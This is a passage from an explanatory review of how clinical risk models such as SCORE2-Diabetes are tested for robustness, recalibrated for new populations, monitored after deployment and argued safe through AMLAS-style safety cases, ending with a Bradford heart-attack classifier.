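*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a method that finds the patients a model predicts worst and describes them in simple rules, so that doctors can see what they have in common. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics that could define a group. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. From the worst 10%, AFISP identified 13 groups, including one of 562 patients with both anaemia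 and nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81.

Differences in case mix may explain part of such a drop. However, when the researchers added training data from the group where the model performed worst, its performance in that group improved, so the model itself also contributed to the drop.

In simulations with a deliberately created group for which the model performed poorly, AFISP found the group 83% of the time, compared with 95% for a much slower exhaustive search. Neither method can find a group that is absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of test data that include few or no people with HIV, which could hide a model's poor performance for them.

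For a diabetes model, the attributes should include some that the model doesn't use. A search of the Dutch data by household income would probably have found the underprediction in low-income patients, whereas a search by blood pressure and cholesterol might have missed it. A search for poor calibration should compare observed and predicted risks rather than use the Brier score. In the two-group example, the higher-risk group has the worse Brier score even though every prediction for that group is correct.

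### Bounding the effect of a specified change

A worst-group search can produce a combination of patients that no real clinic would have. One way to limit this is to have the user specify which variables' distributions can change and which stay fixed. According to El-Hay and Yanover, an earlier method by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria does this, then finds the worst-performing group within those limits.

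In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) argue that it is hard to choose a sensible size for the worst-performing group. In their example, a model uses whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test as a sign of disease. The 20% of patients for whom the model performs worst resemble those of a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They propose instead limiting how far the log-odds of ordering a test could rise or fall among sick and healthy patients. Their method then finds the worst performance within those limits, assuming that everything else stays the same.

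In the earlier heart-test example, doctors at one clinic tested 200 of 1,000 patients, and the model predicted a 30% risk for tested patients and 10% for the rest. On average, 60 tested patients and 80 untested ones had an event, so the doctors tested 43% of the patients who went on to have an event and 16% of those who did not. Suppose cardiologists think that the odds of testing at another clinic could be anywhere from half to twice as high in each of these two groups. At the upper limit, the clinic would test 60% of the first group and 28% of the second, or about 325 patients in all. The model would predict 165 events and 140 would occur, an O/E ratio of 0.85. At the lower limit, the clinic would test about 114 patients and the O/E ratio would be 1.14.

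The result depends on the limits the experts set, and the clinic described earlier, which tested everyone, would be far outside them. The search is also difficult with many variables, and reweighting becomes unreliable when the change is large. Thams and colleagues developed an approximation that works best for small changes. It gave more reliable estimates than reweighting when they tested it on classifying images of people, but its accuracy for clinical models is less certain because the test didn't involve them.

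### Stress tests

A stress test alters patients' records on purpose and measures how the predictions change. Researchers use the word "robust" for many different properties, so a test has to state which alteration it covers. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 publications and found eight meanings:

- altered or noisy inputs
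- missing data
- errors in the recorded outcome
- outcomes that are much rarer than their alternative
- the choice of predictors
- the way the model was built and trained
- new populations or settings
- adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to change the prediction

The review counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and meaning of robustness. Altered inputs were the most common subject, at 27% of the combinations. Images made up 32% and clinical data 16%, while cardiology accounted for 4% and endocrinology, which covers diabetes, for 2%. The review's search ended in March 2023 and used terms such as "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". It would therefore have missed many studies of conventional risk scores, which usually discuss the same problem in terms of external validation.

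The following tests use SCORE2-Diabetes and the newly diagnosed 60-year-old man from earlier. The risks are approximate and come before regional adjustment.

| Test | Change to the record | Risk from the correct record | Risk from the altered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a laboratory value | His HbA1c is 70, but the software fills in an average of 50 | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Change the units | The software reads an HbA1c of 6.7% as 6.7 mmol/mol | 7.4% | 4.8% |
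| Add measurement error | His blood pressure reading is 10 mmHg too high | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Delay a record | His latest HbA1c of 50 hasn't arrived, so the software uses an old value of 70 | 7.4% | 9.0% |

The units test checks the software as much as the model, because the software should reject an HbA1c of 6.7 mmol/mol. To test the effect of random error, researchers add a different random amount to each patient's reading and repeat the test many times. If they run these tests on development data, they can also use the recorded outcomes to see how much calibration and discrimination worsen.

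The alterations should follow the pattern of errors at the new site. For example, deleting HbA1c values at random is too easy a test if most patients with missing values have poorly controlled diabetes. Researchers should also test several levels of missing data, because the York heart-attack model lost accuracy suddenly, at a different level for each predictor.

### What predictors alone can't reveal

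None of these methods can show whether patients with a given profile have the same risk in the new population as in the original one. Suppose again that 80% of the new patients have the higher-risk profile, and that the true risks for the two profiles have risen to 15% and 45%.

| | Estimate from reweighting | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.583 | 0.601 |
| O/E ratio | 1 | 1.5 |
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.242 |

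The estimated C-statistic is close, but the model predicts only two-thirds of the events. Collecting predictors from more patients wouldn't help, because a population with risks of 10% and 30% can have exactly the same predictors as one with risks of 15% and 45%. Any method that uses only those predictors and the development data gives the same answer for both populations, so it must be wrong for at least one.

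A worst-group search has the same limit when predictors define the groups. The worst possible group in the development data consists entirely of higher-risk patients and has a Brier score of 0.21, but the score in the new population is even worse, at 0.242. Researchers can allow for changes in risk by using the outcome to help define the groups, but the search may then include very unlikely populations.

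van Amsterdam reaches the same conclusion from his causal theory. If the setting itself affects the outcome, as well as the mix of patients, data from other settings can't establish either calibration or discrimination in a setting nobody has observed. An assumption about how large the effect could be is then necessary.

### How large would a hidden change have to be?

A sensitivity analysis calculates how large a hidden change in risk would have to be to make the model's treatment decisions wrong. If a clinic treats patients with a risk of 10% or more, the required change for any patient is a factor of 10% divided by the predicted risk. The true risk would have to be twice as high as a predicted risk of 5%, 1.25 times as high as one of 8%, and only 1.11 times as high as one of 9%.

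The service can compare these figures with published results. SCORE2-Diabetes had an O/E ratio of about 1.2 in low-income Dutch patients. If the model underpredicted risk by as much in the new population, it would wrongly leave out patients with a predicted risk between 8.3% and 10%. The service can count these patients now because the count needs only predictors. If 400 of its 3,900 patients fall in this range, the decision to use the model depends heavily on whether such an error is plausible, but if only 40 do, the error's plausibility matters much less.

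Doctors may find it easier to judge how common a specific cause of heart attacks is than to judge an O/E ratio. Suppose the model omits a cause that is present in 25% of patients with each profile in the development population. The table shows how common that cause would have to be in the new population to raise the O/E ratio to 1.25.

| The missing cause multiplies risk by | Share of new patients who would need to have it |
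|---|---|
| 5 | 38% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 81% |
| 1.25 | Impossible, even at 100% |

A doctor who knows the area may know whether a particular cause, such as severe deprivation, affects more than half of the patients. But several weaker causes can add up to the same error, and the analysis can't show whether any of them is more common.

### A test plan for a diabetes model

The health service from the previous section, which wants to use SCORE2-Diabetes to decide whom to offer a statin, could combine these methods. The limits in this plan are examples, and the service's doctors and statisticians would need to agree on the actual limits before seeing any results.

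| Test | Data | Result that would require action |
|---|---|---|
| Compare age, eGFR and HbA1c, separately and in combination | Local predictors and development data | More than 5% of patients have no close match |
| Reweight the development patients | Local averages, sent to the model's developers | Expected O/E ratio outside 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Search for weak groups by age, sex, kidney function and deprivation | Development data with outcomes | O/E ratio above 1.2 in a group that makes up at least 5% of patients |
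| Delete, alter and delay HbA1c and blood pressure values as local clinics do | Local records | More than 2% of patients cross the 10% threshold |
| Calculate the effect of O/E ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 | Local predictions | More than 5% of treatment decisions would be wrong |

The service doesn't have the development records, so it would need the developers' help with the first three tests. It could send them a table of averages instead of patients' records. If a test fails, the service could choose not to use the model for some patients, improve its records, or wait for better evidence.

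The plan should also state how the available evidence differs from the intended use. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* calls this difference the validation gap and offers a way to describe it, but not yet a way to measure it.

Meanwhile, the service can run the model in the background without showing doctors the predictions, and start counting events. If the model predicts an average ten-year risk of 10% for the service's 3,900 patients, spread evenly over time, about 39 should have an event in the first year. An O/E ratio of 1.5 would mean about 58 events, more than chance would be likely to produce. A ratio of 1.2 would take at least three years to distinguish from chance.

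## Can a model be trained or adjusted to work in a new population?

If a risk model predicts too few events, a health service can adjust it rather than discard it. Correcting the average risk requires estimating only one number from local data, and often removes most of the calibration error. Improving how well the model ranks patients by risk takes much more data. Researchers have also tried to train models that need no correction in a new population, but these have rarely done better than ordinary models in benchmark tests.

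### Updating a model in steps

In the earlier example of a risk-relationship shift, a model predicts a 10-year risk of 10% for half of 1,600 patients and 30% for the other half. Their true risks are 15% and 45%, so 480 events occur instead of the predicted 320.

The smallest correction is an intercept update, which adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. Adding 0.58 raises the predictions to 16.6% and 43.4%. The expected total now matches the observed one, but the model still predicts slightly too much risk for one group and too little for the other. Updating the slope as well removes these errors:

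new log-odds = 0.76 + 1.14 × old log-odds

The predictions are now 15% and 45%. Neither update changes the order of the patients, so the C-statistic stays at 0.679.

The slope is harder to estimate than the intercept. With these 1,600 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept update would run from about 0.47 to 0.69, so the intercept clearly needs updating. The interval for the slope would run from about 0.96 to 1.31, which includes 1 (no change). An analyst with these data could reasonably update only the intercept and accept errors of 1.6 percentage points.

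Changing how a model ranks patients by risk requires new coefficients, the weights it gives to each predictor. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 11% for a 60-year-old smoker and 12% for a 65-year-old non-smoker. If smoking raises risk more in the new population, the smoker's true risk may be higher than the non-smoker's. A larger coefficient for smoking can correct the ranking, whereas adjusting the intercept or slope leaves it unchanged.

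Adding a predictor can help more than recalibration. In the earlier example of a missing cause, the 15% risk in the lower-risk group was an average of 5% for patients without the cause and 25% for patients with it. A recalibrated model would still give both kinds of patient a risk of 15%. If clinics recorded the cause and researchers added it to the model, the C-statistic would rise from 0.679 to 0.83.

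Full retraining, the most extensive option, builds a new model from local records. The health service with 3,900 patients would be replacing a model built on 43,706 cardiovascular events with one built on about 390 events. As a compromise, researchers can move the original coefficients only part of the way towards the values that the local data alone would give.

| Update | What researchers estimate | Data from the new population | Can it improve ranking? |
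|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | One number | Event rate and average predicted risk | No |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | Predictions and outcomes for each patient | No |
| Coefficients | One number or more per predictor | Predictors and outcomes, with many more events | Yes |
| New predictors | The same, plus the added predictors | The same, with the new predictors recorded | Yes |
| Full retraining | The whole model | Enough to develop a model from nothing | Yes, but it may also get worse |

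### How SCORE2 adjusts for region

The SCORE2 scores use the most easily obtained kind of data because few countries have large cohorts with ten years of follow-up. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* describes how the developers started from the World Health Organization's cardiovascular death rates, which also define the four risk regions. They multiplied the rate for each age and sex by a factor that converts deaths into all first events, fatal or not. For example, 200 deaths and a factor of 3 would imply 600 events. The factors came from data on 10.8 million people and were lower in the high-risk and very-high-risk regions than elsewhere.

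The developers also calculated what the model would predict for a person with the region's average blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors at each age. Relating these predictions to the estimated event rates gave two constants, a and b, for each sex and region:

adjusted risk = 1 − exp(−exp(a + b × ln(−ln(1 − unadjusted risk))))

The constants *a* and *b* work like an intercept and a slope on a scale suited to survival models. Raising *a* increases everyone's predicted event rate, while setting *b* below 1 brings the predictions closer together. The table shows the constants for men and their effect on the two 60-year-old men from earlier, whose unadjusted risks are 7.9% and 14.1%.

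| Region and examples | Cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 a year | a | b | Newly diagnosed man | Man with diabetes since 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Netherlands, Spain) | Under 100 | −0.5699 | 0.7476 | 8.4% | 12.9% |
| Moderate (Germany, Portugal) | 100 to 149 | −0.1565 | 0.8009 | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| High (Poland, Croatia) | 150 to 299 | 0.3207 | 0.9360 | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Very high (Romania, Bulgaria) | 300 or more | 0.5836 | 0.8294 | 20.3% | 31.2% |

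All eight adjusted risks match those that Pennells and colleagues published. The 7.9% uses the calculator's baseline survival of 0.9605, while the earlier 7.4% used 0.9625, the value printed with the hazard ratios. In the low-risk region, the adjustment raises the first man's risk and lowers the second man's, which a single multiplier could not do.

*SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* states the main assumption, that risk factors have similar relative effects everywhere. Most of the cohorts used to estimate those effects came from low-risk and moderate-risk populations. SCORE2-Diabetes also assumes that its extra predictors don't change the average prediction for each age and sex. Pennells and colleagues tested this mostly in low-risk and moderate-risk regions, where the least adjustment is needed.

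Errors in the adjustment matter most in very-high-risk countries. In simulated populations of people with diabetes aged 40 to 79, SCORE2-Diabetes put 61% of men and 51% of women above a 10% risk in the low-risk region, compared with 96% of men and 94% of women in the very-high-risk region. A clinic that treats patients above 10% risk in a very-high-risk country would therefore treat almost everyone, and its decisions would depend more on the regional constants than on the patients' own measurements.

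### What a regional adjustment leaves uncorrected

The adjustment uses the same constants for everyone of the same sex in a region, so it can't remove differences within a country. In the Dutch test, the O/E ratio was about 1.2 for patients with the lowest incomes and 0.9 for those with the highest. Multiplying every Dutch prediction by 1.05 would change these ratios to about 1.14 and 0.86, making predictions more accurate for the poorest patients but less accurate for the richest.

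A country can also differ from its region. Maung and colleagues found that the moderate-risk version of SCORE2 overpredicted risk in Portugal. The highest risk category is for people with a predicted risk of at least 10%, or at least 7.5% if they are under 50, yet only 40 of the 447 people in it (9%) had an event in nearly nine years. The group comes from one city, Porto, and includes only 63 people with diabetes, so it gives little reason to change the score for patients with diabetes across Portugal.

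Local data can make the adjustment more precise. According to van Daalen and colleagues, the Netherlands, Greece, Switzerland and several other countries recalibrated SCORE, the predecessor of SCORE2, to their own event rates. In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* used a modified SCORE2 method to estimate separate adjustment factors for each sex and ethnic group. The same method could be used to estimate factors for income groups, but it would require reliable event rates for each group.

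A simple way to adjust a model is to scale its event rate using outcomes observed in the new population. *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk* does this for SMART2, a score for people who already have cardiovascular disease. Its developers compared predicted and observed risk in the most representative dataset for each region and used the ratio to scale the event rate. Where no dataset was clearly representative, they averaged the corrections from several cohorts, so the result can be only as representative as those cohorts.

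### Recalibration in Taiwan and Spain

*Adaptation of risk prediction equations for cardiovascular outcomes* adapted CHIME, the Hong Kong model, for hospitals in Taiwan. It kept the model's coefficients and multiplied the predicted risks by a constant for each hospital and outcome. When one constant wasn't enough, it used a different one for each band of predicted risk. The table shows the calibration slopes at the National Cheng Kung University Hospital (NCKUH) and the National Taiwan University Hospital (NTUH). These slopes compare risks directly, so a value well below 1 mostly reflects overprediction.

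| Outcome | NCKUH before | NCKUH after | NTUH before | NTUH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| Stroke | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Heart failure | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.05 |

Estimating only a few new constants improved the equations greatly. The researchers estimated the constants on one half of the patients and tested them on the other half. However, they repeated the random split until the two halves had similar characteristics and event rates, which made the test easy to pass. The test also doesn't measure how well the adjusted equations would work at a third hospital or in later years.

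The bands also create abrupt jumps. At NCKUH, an original stroke risk of 8.0% becomes 4.7%, while 8.1% becomes 3.9%, so the patient with the higher CHIME risk now has the lower prediction. At NTUH, 16.9% becomes 6.2%, while 17.0% becomes 13.1%. A single blood pressure reading could account for a 0.1-point difference in original risk. A smooth correction, such as an intercept and slope, avoids both problems.

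In the Spanish study, all 18 scores were well calibrated after Enguita Germán and colleagues recalibrated those that needed it. The scores then differed mainly in how well they ranked patients. Recalibration can therefore make an outdated score usable, but it can't fix a score that ranks patients poorly.

### Training for robustness

Recalibration needs some information about the target population. Robust training tries to do without it by changing how researchers build the model.

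The simplest approach is to pool data from many sites. The model is fitted to a wider range of patients, and peculiarities of individual sites tend to cancel out. Pennells and colleagues estimated the new coefficients for SCORE2-Diabetes separately in each data source and then combined them. The coefficients differed little between sources, which supports using them elsewhere. Pooling doesn't provide the average risk at the next site, so the developers still needed the regional adjustment.

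Invariant training aims to use only predictors that have the same relationship with the outcome at every training site. In the earlier heart-test example, tested patients had a 30% risk at the clinic that tested selectively and a 14% risk at the clinic that tested everyone. Because "test ordered" is linked to a different risk at each clinic, invariant training penalises its use. A model with no other predictor would then give everyone a risk of 14%. This matches the average risk at both clinics, but the C-statistic at the selective clinic falls from 0.63 to 0.5.

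The method can detect an unstable predictor only if the training sites differ in whatever makes it unstable. If it were trained on records from ten clinics that all order tests selectively, it would miss the instability this causes. It also can't help when an unrecorded cause of cardiovascular disease is more common at some sites, because then no single formula using the recorded predictors is accurate at every site.

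Distributionally robust training optimises the model's worst result instead of its average result. Suppose 900 patients at one site have a 10% risk and 100 patients with the same profile at another site have a 20% risk. Ordinary training on the pooled data predicts 11% for everyone, so the O/E ratio is 0.91 at the large site and 1.82 at the small one. A robust method that minimises the worst site's Brier score predicts 20% for everyone. The small site's ratio becomes 1, but the large site's falls to 0.5. The prediction matches the small site's risk because outcomes there are harder to predict, which gives that site the higher Brier score even when the predictions for both sites are correct.

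Another proposal is to use only causes of the outcome as predictors. Van Amsterdam's theory gives a reason to expect such a model to stay calibrated when the mix of patients changes. But a cardiovascular score would lose information if it dropped predictors that are partly signs of existing disease, such as eGFR.

### What benchmark tests have found

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* includes 15 prediction tasks, two of them about diabetes. An ordinary model that predicted whether hospital patients with diabetes would be readmitted within 30 days was 5.9 percentage points less accurate for patients admitted from a new source, such as a different kind of referral. A model that predicted a diabetes diagnosis was 4.5 points less accurate for patients of a different race from those it was trained on.

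A comparison of ordinary and robust training methods across the tasks found that robust training could reduce the drop in accuracy from the original population to the new one, but it also lowered accuracy in the original population. Models that were more accurate in the original population were generally also more accurate in the new one. A smaller drop is therefore not enough reason to prefer a model, since it may only reflect lower accuracy in the original population.

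Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They tested eight methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays from several hospitals. No method consistently beat ordinary training on the X-rays, but some gave limited gains on the intensive-care records when the researchers introduced artificial differences between hospitals.

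Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal approach on 16 tasks in health, employment, education and other fields in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* In every task, models with all available predictors were more accurate than models with only causal ones, in both the original and the new populations. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when applied to the new populations.

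This is strong evidence against dropping useful predictors to make a model more robust, but it doesn't refute van Amsterdam's theory. His result concerns calibration, which can worsen while accuracy stays the same. Nobody has shown in these benchmarks that a causal cardiovascular score would keep its calibration better than an ordinary one.

### Foundation models trained on health records

A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large dataset before researchers adapt it to a particular task. With health records, it typically treats each patient's history as a sequence of coded events and learns to predict the next one. It might learn, for example, that several codes and prescriptions all indicate poorly controlled diabetes, which could make it less dependent on any one code. But the sequence also reflects local habits, such as how often doctors order tests, and a larger dataset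 doesn't remove their influence.

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained foundation models on records from up to 1.8 million patients at one American medical centre and tested whether their predictions of outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission stayed accurate over time. In tasks where performance declined, the AUROC of the best-known type of foundation model fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for logistic regression on counts of codes. All the patients came from the same centre, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models would work in another health system.

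In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases. They trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it unchanged on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark, where its discrimination was only slightly lower on average. This is encouraging, but both countries have universal health care and detailed national records, and a model with good discrimination can still be poorly calibrated.

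*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a different way to use these models. For each new patient, the software would find the most similar patients in its records and report how many there were and what happened to them. If it found too few, it would refer the decision to a clinician. The doctor could then see when a prediction relies on extrapolation. But if similar patients have a higher risk in the new population, the software wouldn't show this, because its comparison patients come from existing records.

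### What to monitor after deployment

Even a well-adjusted model can lose accuracy as patients, treatments and records change. The software system in *DEPLOYR* (2023), which runs models inside hospital records, stores each prediction and pairs it with the outcome once that becomes available. It also tracks the distributions of predictors, predictions and outcomes. For a cardiovascular model, a service could track the following:

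| What to track | Typical delay | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictors and share of missing values | Weeks | Different patients, a new laboratory method or a gap in the records |
| Share of patients above the treatment threshold | Weeks | The same causes, with a direct effect on prescribing |
| Use of statins and newer diabetes drugs | Months | Lower risk for patients with the same predictors |
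| O/E ratio, overall and in subgroups | A year or more | Miscalibration, effective treatment or a change in how hospitals record events |

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance, because the predictors can change without harming the model, which can also fail when they stay the same. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that detecting harmless changes is still useful because it shows what the model can tolerate.

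A model that predicts ten-year outcomes takes a long time to evaluate. If newer diabetes drugs lowered the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio to 0.88, the service with 3,900 patients and 39 expected events a year would need at least six years of data to distinguish the change from chance. A region with ten times as many patients could do so in less than a year.

One common monitoring method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small discrepancies until they are too large to ignore:

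new total = previous total + observed events − expected events − allowance

The analyst resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and the method raises an alarm if the total passes a chosen limit. The service expects about ten events each quarter. With an allowance of 2.5 events and a true O/E ratio of 1.5, the total rises by about 2.4 each quarter, so it would pass a limit of 12.5 after about five quarters and a limit of 25 after about ten. The higher limit gives fewer false alarms but leaves patients undertreated for longer. If the ratio were only 1.2, the excess would be smaller than the allowance, and the problem could go unnoticed for years.

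*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off with artificial changes to patient data. It monitored the gap in a model's performance between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In a small test on diabetes and sepsis models, the monitor detected four of six changes at every alarm limit. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations increased the average delay in detecting those four from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods. The paper recommends no default limit, because the right limit depends on the harm of a late alarm and the work that a false alarm creates.

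Treatment prompted by the model complicates the comparison further. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) studies this problem and applies a CUSUM to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. When the researchers left the calculator unchanged, the CUSUM raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they retrained it continually, the calculator stayed well calibrated. Nausea follows surgery within hours or days, so new outcomes arrive fast enough to keep such a model current. Outcomes for a ten-year cardiovascular model take much longer to arrive, so it can't be updated nearly as quickly.

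### When to update, and how updating can do harm

The service should investigate an alarm before updating the model. If a hospital has changed its diagnosis codes, the service should correct the data. If the model seems to overpredict only because doctors treated the patients it flagged, the service should leave the predictions as they are. Updating makes sense when the risk itself has changed and the error is large enough to affect treatment.

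Updating too readily can also make a good model worse. In the practice with 600 patients and 60 expected events, chance alone could produce an O/E ratio of 1.27. Raising all predicted risks by 27% would then make a perfectly calibrated model overpredict. Giving the local result less weight when it is based on few events, as in the earlier Bayesian estimate, makes this less likely.

The choice of training data matters as well. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, simulated repeated updates of a model for people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severely high blood glucose in a week. The data covered 496 people in four American datasets and about 11,300 weekly observations. The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient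 in only one batch, and compared four strategies:

| Strategy | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All earlier batches | High, stable AUC and the most consistent predictions |
| Subset retraining | A random sample of all earlier batches, about the size of one batch | AUC similar to full retraining |
| Last-batch retraining | Only the most recent batch | Less stable AUC and larger gaps between groups of patients |
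| No retraining | The first batch | Generally lower AUC, but not always the worst |

The comparison between subset and last-batch retraining is the most informative because both used similar amounts of data. Last-batch retraining therefore probably performed poorly because it used only the most recent patients, not because it had too few observations. The gaps between groups defined by sex, age, and caregivers' income and education were also consistently larger with this strategy.

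These results may not carry over to cardiovascular risk. With 99 to 181 people in each dataset, the average batch had only about 17 to 30 patients, so one unusual batch could have a large effect. Each batch also contained new patients, so the study can't fully separate changes over time from differences between people. Older data could do more harm in a cardiovascular model than they did here, because they may predate important treatments.

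Bilionis and colleagues also counted how often an update flipped a patient's prediction from low to high risk or back. A model can keep the same AUC while many individual predictions flip, and those patients may then receive different advice even though their health hasn't changed. But some flips are corrections. In the worked example, a clinic with a 12% threshold would start treating all 800 lower-risk patients after the intercept update, correctly, because their true risk is 15%. Before releasing an update, a service can run the old and new versions on the same patients, count how many cross the threshold in each direction, and check whether the changes fall mainly on one group.

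## How do safety arguments state that a clinical model is robust?

Showing that a model is safe to use takes more than a C-statistic or an O/E ratio. Someone must also decide which errors could harm patients, how rare those errors must be, and which tests would show that they are rare enough. Safety engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. A safety case written for one environment therefore doesn't establish that the system is safe in another.

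A safety argument starts from hazards, which are potential sources of harm to patients. The risk of a hazard combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. For a heart-attack model, one hazard is that a doctor mistakes a high-risk patient for a low-risk one because of the model's output. A safety requirement is something the system must do to control a hazard. For example, the model might have to detect at least 90% of the men and 90% of the women who go on to have a heart attack. The safety case then presents the argument that the system meets its requirements and that meeting them makes it safe enough.

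### How to read a GSN diagram

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram with arrows leading from the main claim at the top down to the evidence. The examples below concern a classifier that looks for cancer in chest X-rays. They adapt two of Hawkins and colleagues' examples and add some invented details.

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
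| Goal | A claim that is either true or false | The classifier detects cancer equally well when an X-ray is rotated by up to 15 degrees |
| Strategy | How a claim divides into smaller claims | Argue separately for each type of X-ray machine |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Three types of machine in use in UK hospitals |
| Justification | Why a step in the reasoning is acceptable | Staff almost never position a patient more than 15 degrees out of line |
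| Solution | Evidence for a claim | Test results for X-rays rotated one degree at a time |

Only the solutions are evidence. Context and justifications explain how to interpret a claim but don't prove it. An argument is weak if its solutions don't support the goals above them, even when the diagram has a solution under every goal.

A reader can check a link by asking whether the upper claim could be false even if everything beneath it were true. In the example, the classifier might fail on a fourth type of machine despite perfect test results, but the goal would still be true because the context excludes that machine. If the goal covered every hospital, the same evidence would be too weak.

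### What AMLAS asks for

Hawkins and colleagues describe AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Despite the name, many of its examples are medical.

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes where the system will operate and decides which of its safety requirements the model must help to meet |
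| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the model and checks them through expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data management | Specifies and collects data for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Builds and tests candidate models, and records the reasons for each choice |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model against every requirement, independently of the developers |
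| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and checks that the whole system still meets its safety requirements |

At the end of each stage, the team completes a template for one part of the GSN diagram. The team can repeat stages. For example, it may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirements if verification shows that the model fails in some conditions.

In the second stage, the team must always write both performance requirements and robustness requirements. Performance means quantitative results such as accuracy. Robustness means that the model still performs well on inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data. In an example about pedestrian detection, one performance requirement is an accuracy of at least 0.93 within a defined area. One robustness requirement is that the component "shall identify a person irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera".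 If few people in the test were sitting, a model could miss nearly all of them and still meet the first requirement, but it would fail the second.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest finding robustness requirements by listing the ways the inputs can vary. Their examples include differences between patients of different ethnicities, the limits of measuring equipment and the known ways a technology fails. For a diabetes model, the list could include missing HbA1c values and different methods of measuring blood pressure.

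This definition of robustness covers changes in the inputs but not risk-relationship shifts, in which the inputs can look the same and carry a different risk. A model could meet every such robustness requirement and still predict half the true number of heart attacks in another country. Other parts of the guidance partly address this problem. For instance, the description of the operating environment should cover local practice, because predictions of death in intensive care depend heavily on which patients a hospital admits.

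The third stage sets four kinds of requirement for the data:

- Relevance: the data must match the intended setting. A team that uses American hospital data for a British prognosis system should state how patients, policies and equipment differ, and what effect this has.
- Completeness: the data must cover the range of conditions in which the model will operate.
- Accuracy: measurements and labels must be correct. In one study that the guidance cites, a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.
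- Balance: important groups need enough examples. The guidance criticises a kidney-failure model whose training data were 93.6% male.

For verification, the team collects a separate dataset of difficult but realistic cases to find where the model fails. The developers must not see this dataset, because they could then correct the model's errors on those cases without making it robust to similar ones. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of independence to match how critical the model is, and they mention data from different hospitals as one option. They don't require external validation for every model.

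### The Bradford heart-attack classifier

Ozturk built his safety case at York under supervisors including Ibrahim Habli, a co-author of AMLAS. The model is intended to support general practitioners (GPs). A GP would see its result during a routine diabetes review, consider it alongside the patient's record and make the decision.

The thesis, dated September 2025, uses the Connected Bradford records of 69,075 adults with type 2 diabetes. Of these, 6,908 (10%) had a recorded heart attack. The final dataset had 22 variables, including blood pressure, cholesterol, HbA1c, kidney and liver tests, age, sex and ethnicity. It didn't include smoking, medication or time since diagnosis.

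The outcome was "yes" if a patient's record contained any code for a heart attack and "no" otherwise. Ozturk used data leading up to the heart attack for patients who had one, and data up to the latest visit for the others. He describes the result as an event classifier, not a full model of risk over time. A patient followed for one year and another followed for 20 both count as "no" if neither has had a heart attack, so the model's output has no time frame. Nobody could compare it with a ten-year treatment threshold or use it to calculate a ten-year O/E ratio.

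Ozturk used 80% of the patients for development and 20% for testing. He trained four types of model and combined their predictions in an ensemble, using logistic regression to weight them. Because few patients had a heart attack, he also tried three ways to stop the models from being biased towards the majority who did not. Class weighting makes errors on heart-attack patients count for more, oversampling adds more examples of them, and undersampling leaves out some of the other patients.

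| Method | Ensemble accuracy | Ensemble F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.9892 | 0.9224 |
| Class weighting | 0.9948 | 0.9556 |
| Oversampling | 0.9854 | 0.9280 |
| Undersampling | 0.9568 | 0.9388 |

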